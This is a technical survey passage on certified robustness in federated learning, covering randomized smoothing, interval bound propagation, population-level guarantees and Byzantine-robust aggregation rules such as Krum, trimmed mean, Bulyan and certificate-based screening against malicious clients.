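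A better proof can't enlarge the radius either, because for every perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a model with the same class probabilities whose vote changes under that perturbation. A larger guarantee needs more information about the model or a different kind of noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to regions that are not ℓ₂ balls, as well as several negative results about the method.

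Certified accuracy at a small ℓ∞ radius can't replace accuracy under attack at 8/255, because the certificate covers every attack within its radius but not the larger changes that 8/255 allows.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, using the best of their noise levels for each radius. The second column converts the radius for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

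| ℓ₂ radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy, by 23 points from the first row to the last. The results are from 2019 and used a ResNet-50. Better models have since improved on them, but the trade-off remains.

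Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and one ImageNet image took 110. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours on one card. Federation spreads this work across clients, so 100 clients with 100 test images each would need only 25 minutes on such cards, though a phone would take much longer.

The deployed model also has to run many times for each prediction. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the smoothed model reached 65% accuracy. It abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, but this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies.

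An attacker can exploit this to cause abstentions. In the example with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 is inside the certified radius, but it can lower the class's probability to 0.53. The classifier would then usually abstain after a vote of 100 copies. If abstentions are unacceptable, the trainer should certify a smaller radius within which the class keeps a clear majority. A radius of 0.19 would keep its probability at 0.7 or more.

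### Training for certificates in a federation

Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ₂ distance of about 14, over 40 times the certified radius of 0.32. A model trained only on clean images often misclassifies images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues add noise during training.

*Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021) combines this noise with federated adversarial training. In its method, Fed-SmoothAdv, each client draws a few noise vectors for every input, then searches an ℓ₂ ball for the perturbation that most lowers the correct class's average probability over the noisy copies. The client trains on the perturbed input with the noise added, and the server averages the models as in FedAvg.

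They trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, 100 of whom took part in each of 150 rounds. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was slightly below that of central training. With σ = 0.5, it was lower at small radii but extended to larger ones. The results were the same whether the data was split evenly, with each class supplying 10% of a client's images, or was non-IID, with one class supplying 50%.

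This is weak evidence that certified accuracy holds up on non-IID data. Each client held 500 images, 500,000 in all, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Each image must therefore have been on ten clients on average, so the clients had far more data than separate owners would have. The split was also much less skewed than the one that caused large losses under attack in other studies. Each client had half its images in one class and the rest spread over the other nine, rather than images from only two classes.

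The experiments also do not show how much the adversarial search contributes. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of the smoothed model is critical, because ordinary training and adversarial training without noise both gave poor certified accuracy. But they did not test training with noise alone, and the noise may account for most of the gain.

Their comparison of two search methods supports the same conclusion. One method backpropagates through the noisy copies. The other estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone, by averaging the noise vectors weighted by the correct class's probability, and makes training two to three times as fast. With only two noise vectors for 3,072 pixel values, the estimate's direction is almost random, and its cosine with the true gradient is typically below 0.03. Yet the two methods gave almost the same certified accuracy, so the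 direction of the perturbation may matter little here.

In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) asked when federation helps. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among clients and trained ResNet18 on randomly transformed images. With four clients, each had enough data to train a good model alone, but with 10 or 20, FedAvg improved certified robustness to rotation by over 20% compared with local training, and the clients' results varied less.

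Their certificates for rotation are computed by adding noise to the angle instead of the pixels. If the noise is uniform between −10 and 10 degrees and the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified angle is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 degrees. Such a certificate covers rotations that change the pixels too much to fit in a small ℓp ball.

Clients that want different certificates can still train together. Alfarra and colleagues first trained a shared model without transformations, then let each client fine-tune it for pixel noise, rotation or translation. At low noise levels, this gave much better certified accuracy than robust local training and took less computation. The advantage was larger with 100 clients.

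Alfarra and colleagues also tried pulling each client's weights towards the average during training while letting each client keep its own model. This beat plain FedAvg at almost every strength of the pull. For rotation and translation on CIFAR-10, the models that stayed closest to the average did best. In all these experiments they divided the data evenly, and they leave non-IID clients to future work.

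More recent work makes smoothing easier to apply. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) adapts an existing model to noise by training a small number of parameters, instead of training a noise-tolerant model from scratch. In a federation, clients could send only those parameters. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) extends the certificates to inputs that mix continuous and discrete data. A hospital model that reads a scan and a coded diagnosis would need this if an attacker could change both.

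### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies predictions without random sampling. It starts with an interval for each input coordinate and computes intervals for the values in each successive layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer with weight matrix W. If the inputs lie within ε of x₀ in every coordinate, the outputs lie within |W|ε of Wx₀, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights and ε stands for a vector with ε in every entry. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to each end of the interval. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction cannot change within the input intervals.

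IBP works directly with the ℓ∞ ball, so it avoids the loss from converting an ℓ₂ guarantee. According to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary operations. This is far less than the 100,000 passes used for smoothing, and the deployed model needs only one pass per prediction.

However, the intervals can be far too wide. Suppose a network computes two hidden values, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₂, and then the score 2a − 3b. This equals 2x₁ − x₂, the score of the earlier linear classifier. For the input (0.4, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the true lowest score is 0.3. IBP bounds a between 0.4 and 0.8 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so its lower bound on the score is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, and it gives no certificate. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest a, which needs a low x₂, with the highest b, which needs a high x₂.

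This error can grow with every layer, so networks usually need special training before IBP can certify much. The training pushes the correct class's lower bound above every other class's upper bound, as described in *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026). Each client could do this on its own data, since the loss requires only its inputs and the current weights.

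Such training restricts the network and can lower its accuracy. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a related deterministic method that also trains the network to have tight bounds. With the same small network, smoothing certified more inputs at all but the smallest ℓ₂ radii. They attribute the gap to the deterministic method's training, which can drive many of the weights to zero.

Averaging changes the weights, so a client's certificate for its local model does not by itself cover the shared model. IBP can address this by letting the weights vary as well as the inputs. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) does this for models whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. It multiplies intervals of weights by intervals of inputs and certifies every model in a box of weights at once.

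A box that contains all the clients' weights also contains their average, so a certificate for the box covers the shared model. For example, suppose two clients have linear models with weights (2, −1) and (1.8, −1.2). For the input (0.4, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, the lowest score in the box is 1.8 × 0.3 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. This is positive, so no model in the box changes its prediction. The averaged model's own lowest score is 0.24. In deep networks, the box is likely to be too large for useful bounds, and certifying the shared model after averaging is simpler.

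### From test inputs to the population

Each certificate concerns one input. To bound the error on new inputs, the clients can certify predictions on held-out data and count the successes. Let ĉ be the certified accuracy at radius r on n independent held-out inputs. Let q be the true share of inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout the ball of radius r. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

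$$q\;\ge\;\hat c-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The term α accounts for false certificates from smoothing and is zero for IBP. The last term accounts for an unrepresentative sample. If the certified accuracy is 60% on 10,000 inputs, then with 95% probability q is at least 58.7%. The worst-case error rate on new inputs is therefore at most 41.3% under any attack within the radius.

The bound also holds at every radius at once with the same sampling margin of 1.2 points, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. As with attack-based tests, this margin grows if the trainer also uses these inputs to choose the model or the noise level.

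The bound's guarantee for clients depends on where the inputs come from. If every training client supplies fresh inputs from its own distribution, the bound covers the average over those clients, even if their data are non-IID. With ten clients of equal weight and 1,000 inputs each, the margin is still 1.2 points. If one of the ten has only 50 inputs, the margin rises to 2.1 points, because that client's result is less certain but still counts for a tenth of the average.

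A trainer may instead want the certified accuracy for a mix of classes that differs from the clients' mix. *FedCert* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this. Each client certifies the shared model on its own test data and sends the server its certified accuracy and its class shares. The server then looks for client weights that make the combined class shares match the expected ones.

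Suppose the model's certified accuracy is 80% on one class and 40% on another. Client A has 900 test images, 90% of them from the first class, and client B has 100, 90% of them from the second. Their certified accuracies are 76% and 44%, so weighting the clients by number of test images gives 72.8% overall. If the classes are equally common in use, FedCert gives each client half the weight and gets 60%, the correct value.

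When no weights match the expected mix exactly, the error in expected certified accuracy is at most the ℓ₂ distance between the two sets of class shares, multiplied by

$$Q=\sqrt{\sum_j (L_j-\bar L)^2}$$

where Lⱼ is the certified accuracy on class j and L̄ is the mean over classes. In the example, Q is 0.28, so a distance of 0.1 causes an error of at most 2.8 points.

FedCert had a lower estimation error than size weighting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its estimate can still be too high. It also assumes that images of the same class have the same distribution on every client. Two hospitals with different scanners would violate this assumption even if their patients had the same diseases. The server draws random groups of clients and keeps the one that best matches the expected class shares. By default, a group has ten of the 100 clients, or about 1,000 test images, which leaves a sampling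 error of roughly ±3 points, compared with ±1 if all the clients contributed.

A claim about clients outside the federation requires the stronger assumption that the tested and new clients are drawn independently from the same population. Each tested client's certified accuracy then counts as one observation, so the sampling margin for the population average is 12 percentage points with 100 tested clients and 39 with ten, regardless of how many inputs each client has.

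Najafi and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the share of new clients with high error, also works with certificates. If clients report the share of inputs without a correct certificate, the theorem covers every attack within the radius instead of one stated attack, with a small allowance for false certificates. In tests with ordinary error rates, they computed the bound from 500 simulated clients, and it held for a population of those clients and 500 unseen ones.

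If the new clients come from a different population, the server can look for the worst reweighting of the reported errors within a stated limit. This covers a change in how common each kind of client is, but not the arrival of a new kind. To cover new kinds, Najafi and colleagues have clients report their worst-case loss over Wasserstein balls of several radii. All these guarantees depend on clients reporting their results honestly.

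## Keeping the guarantee when some clients are malicious

The convergence and generalisation theorems for federated adversarial training assume that every client follows the algorithm. A malicious client can send the server any weights it likes, and averaging does not limit its influence. Suppose nine honest clients return 1 for some weight. A malicious tenth client can make the average −5 by sending −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Researchers call such clients Byzantine, a term that also covers clients that send wrong values because of a fault. Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, note that standard distributed training, which relies on averaging, cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client.

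Some methods also rely on the losses that clients report, so a malicious client can gain influence by misreporting its loss. It would claim a low loss under slack training, which gives more weight to clients with low losses, and a high loss under DRFA, which favors high losses.

### What every defence has to assume

The server can replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates. If half or more of the clients are malicious, no such rule can work, because the server cannot tell which group is honest.

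An honest majority is not enough either. According to *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026), robustness is unachievable if honest clients may differ without limit. For example, suppose six clients return 0 for some weight and four return 1. The correct average is 0.4 if all ten are honest and 0 if the four are malicious. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any value it chooses is wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them. If the four return 1,000 instead of 1, the error is at least 200.

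Theorems therefore limit how much honest clients differ. Let b be the malicious share of the clients, and let s² be an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. Tupitsa and colleagues call a rule robust if its output ĝ stays close to the honest clients' average ḡ in the following sense, for some constant c:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-\bar g\|^2\;\le\;c\,b\,s^2$$

No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Adversarial training tends to increase client drift, which increases s and weakens the protection any of these rules can give.

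### Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan

Let n be the number of clients in a round and f the number of malicious clients that the rule should withstand.

- Krum keeps one update and discards the rest. It chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
- Trimmed mean treats each weight separately and averages the n − 2f values closest to the median.
- Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates, then takes a trimmed mean of them.

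Suppose four honest clients return 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and a malicious client returns −50. The plain average is −9.14. With f = 1, Krum gives 1.0 and trimmed mean gives 0.97, both close to the honest average of 1.075. But both rules also discard the honest value of 1.4.

In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues tested these rules with adversarial training on 51 clients. They used the most malicious clients each rule is designed to withstand, which is 24 for Krum and trimmed mean and 12 for Bulyan. Against trimmed mean and Bulyan, the malicious clients tried to stop training from converging by sending harmful updates that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. The table gives robust accuracy.

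| Rule | Malicious clients | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | – | 90.92% | – | 69.41% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 92.82% | 46.20% | 69.07% | 50.54% |
| Bulyan | 12 | 92.71% | 79.01% | 69.97% | 60.09% |
| Krum | 24 | 81.82% | 0.29% | 70.02% | 4.19% |

Robust accuracy held up best with Bulyan, but Bulyan was tested with half as many malicious clients. The figures for trimmed mean and Bulyan are the highest from each run. With trimmed mean on MNIST, robust accuracy fell quickly after its peak.

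Clean accuracy was a poor indicator of how much robustness was lost. With trimmed mean on MNIST, robust accuracy halved under attack, while clean accuracy fell by only about five points, from 99.03% to 93.98%.

Krum's failure was more dangerous because the standard PGD test missed it. The malicious clients made the MNIST model look robust, with 81.99% accuracy under that test, slightly higher than without an attack. The apparent robustness came from gradient masking, and robust accuracy was only 0.29% under a better test. Krum is especially vulnerable because it adopts one client's update whole. The same deception did not work against trimmed mean or Bulyan, which combine several updates.

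These results come from small networks and IID data, and each client sent its weights after a single batch. Honest updates probably differ more from one another when clients train for longer on non-IID data, which would make malicious updates harder to detect.

### Screening each round with certificates

Many federations have thousands of clients but use only a few in each round, so malicious clients can outnumber honest ones by chance. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) warns that robust rules may then fail to converge. If 175 of 500 clients are malicious and the server draws five, at least three are malicious in 23% of rounds. With only 25 malicious clients, this happens in about one round in 1,000, but the chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 65%.

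*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence for such rounds. The server checks each new shared model with abstract interpretation, which bounds a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. The simplest form uses interval bounds. This defence uses zonotopes, which are more precise because they track how values depend on one another.

A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. In the earlier network with a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₂ and score 2a − 3b, interval bounds gave a minimum score of −0.1, although the true minimum was 0.3. With zonotopes, x₁ is 0.4 + 0.1u and x₂ is 0.2 + 0.1v, so the score is 0.6 + 0.2u − 0.1v, with a minimum of exactly 0.3. The bounds become less precise when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative.

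In each round, the server does the following:

1. It combines the clients' updates by a median rule.
2. On data that no client trains on, it measures the new model's clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy.
3. It computes a certification loss, which is the largest amount by which the bounds allow a wrong class's score to exceed the correct one's, averaged over the inputs.
4. It accepts the model if each accuracy is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the certification loss has changed by at most 10%. Otherwise it skips the round.

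The experiments had 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, and five clients took part in each round. Once at least three malicious clients were in the same round, they tried to install a model with a hidden weakness. One version relied on gradient masking, and another contained a backdoor, which makes the model err when a particular pattern appears in an input. The table gives the MNIST results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, radius 0.25 | Certified accuracy, radius 0.1 | Certification loss, radius 0.25 |
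|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adversarial training | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% | 33 |
| Masked gradients | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% | 44,000 |
| Backdoor | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% | 202 |

Both tampered models did better than the honest one under PGD but worse under certification. At the training radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was zero for all three models, so the difference showed only in the certification loss. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1/255, certified accuracy was 60% for the honest model, 41% for the backdoored model, and 0% for the model with masked gradients.

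Zizzo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew exactly which images the server would certify and adapted the model to them. When the server checked only certified accuracy at radius 0.1, this attacker could hide a weakness to larger perturbations. When the server also checked the certification loss at radius 0.25, the attack found no solution for 500 images in 72 hours. Matching the loss on more images also made the tampered model actually more robust. On CIFAR-10, the attack did not produce a working model.

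This is good evidence that the screening works against one strong attack, but it doesn't prove that the screening always works. Certifying one image can take several seconds, so the server used only 1,000 images for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. The screening also requires the server to have trustworthy data of its own, which a server that coordinates hospitals may not have.

The 10% tolerance could also let attackers degrade the model gradually. A model that loses a tenth of its accuracy in each of ten accepted rounds keeps only 35% of its original accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers join at random and cannot coordinate such a decline.

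### Unusual clients may be honest

A filter that removes unusual updates can also remove those from the hospital with the old scanner. If it does so in every round, the shared model never learns from that hospital's data, and the worst-client risk may rise. Worst-client training instead gives such a client more weight.

*Lorica* shows how hard it is to tell malicious clients from honest ones. In a test with 15 non-IID clients, one trained on wrong labels. After local adversarial training, its adapter had drifted away from most of the others but overlapped with those of some honest clients with unusual data. Keeping only the adapters that lay close together improved average accuracy, at the risk of losing what the unusual clients had learned.

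*Lorica*'s own rule groups similar clients and looks for outliers within each group. The server computes the median distance from the group's centre and the median deviation from that distance, then removes clients whose distance exceeds the median by more than a set number of these deviations. For example, if the distances are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, the median is 2 and the median deviation is 1. With a limit of three deviations, the server removes the client at 9. This rule is less likely to remove an unusual hospital if its group includes a few similar ones, but it may still remove a hospital unlike all others. Malicious clients that resemble one another might also form their own group and pass the test.

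When 5 to 15% of the 15 clients (at most about two) were malicious, *Lorica* kept higher clean and robust accuracy than its predecessor combined with a median or trimmed mean. The data were only mildly non-IID, and the malicious clients tried to damage the model rather than make it look robust. The tests therefore don't show whether the rule would stop the kind of deception that defeated Krum.

The server can also make honest updates more alike before filtering them, a step called pre-aggregation in *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such defences. For example, it can average the updates in random pairs. This halves the variance of honest updates, but one malicious client corrupts the average of its whole pair. With four malicious clients out of 20, up to four of the ten averages are corrupted, so the malicious share of what the server filters can double from 20% to 40%.

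Two methods use more information than the distances between updates. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), the server learns each client's weight in the average together with the model. The reported gains are clearest when client data differ greatly and many clients are malicious. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server has a trusted dataset and groups clients by loss. This method needs only one honest client, so trusted data can remove the need for an honest majority. Both methods are for federated learning without adversarial training. With adversarial training, the server would have to judge updates by their robust loss, which gradient masking could make look too low.

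### Theorems that cover both threats

*Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence when malicious clients and perturbed inputs are both present. Each honest client perturbs its examples to raise a penalised loss, as in WAFL, and sends the server one gradient. The server discards a fixed share of the gradients, starting with the largest in norm, and averages the rest.

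The theorem requires fewer than a third of the clients to be malicious. To see why, suppose six honest clients each send a gradient of 1 and three malicious clients each send −0.99. The server discards the three longest gradients, all from honest clients, and the remaining six almost cancel.

For nonconvex losses, the theorem guarantees only that gradients become small. Let σ be the largest distance between the gradient on one example and the average gradient. If the server discards exactly the malicious share b and clients solve the inner maximisation exactly, the theorem's limit on the root-mean-square gradient approaches

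$$\frac{1-b}{1-3b}\,\sigma$$

as the number of rounds grows. The limit is 1.29σ with 10% malicious clients and 7σ with 30%. Even with none it is σ, which may be large because a single example's gradient can be far from the average. The theorem also requires a smooth loss and a penalty strong enough to make the inner problem strongly concave, and it does not cover several local steps per round.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method by training a logistic regression spam detector with 20 clients, three of them malicious. The table shows the share of test emails misclassified when an adversary could shift each one by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.3.

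| Malicious gradients | Robust training, plain average | Screening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long | 49.1% | 31.7% | 23.2% |
| Ordinary length | 22.9% | 31.6% | 27.8% |

Combining the two defences prevented the near-total failure in the first row. But when malicious gradients had an ordinary length, screening made the results worse, probably because it removed honest gradients instead.

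*Lorica* also has a convergence theorem, but it assumes that the filtered update equals the honest clients' update on average. This assumption fails if a malicious client passes the filter and always pushes in the same direction. For example, if nine honest clients send 1 and a malicious client sends −1, the average is 0.8 in every round instead of 1. So the theorem assumes that the filter has already removed the systematic effect of an attack.

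Tupitsa and colleagues prove results for minimax training in general, under a condition related to strong convexity and concavity that deep networks do not satisfy. If honest clients differ, an error proportional to the malicious share remains however long training lasts. Their MNIST test uses a weak adversary that adds the same perturbation to every input. In their most accurate method, clients repeat one another's computations to catch cheating, which requires access to the same data. Federated learning is meant to avoid such sharing.

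None of these theorems shows that a deep network reaches low worst-case risk when some clients are malicious. Certificates for the finished model can still give a guarantee if the server computes them itself, on trusted inputs that no client has seen.

If the clients run the certification themselves, some may lie about the results. If 100 clients report their certified accuracy and at most ten are malicious, the server can drop the ten highest reports and average the rest. The result cannot exceed the average of the honest clients' reports, whatever the malicious clients claim, but it may be far below that average if the honest clients' results vary widely.
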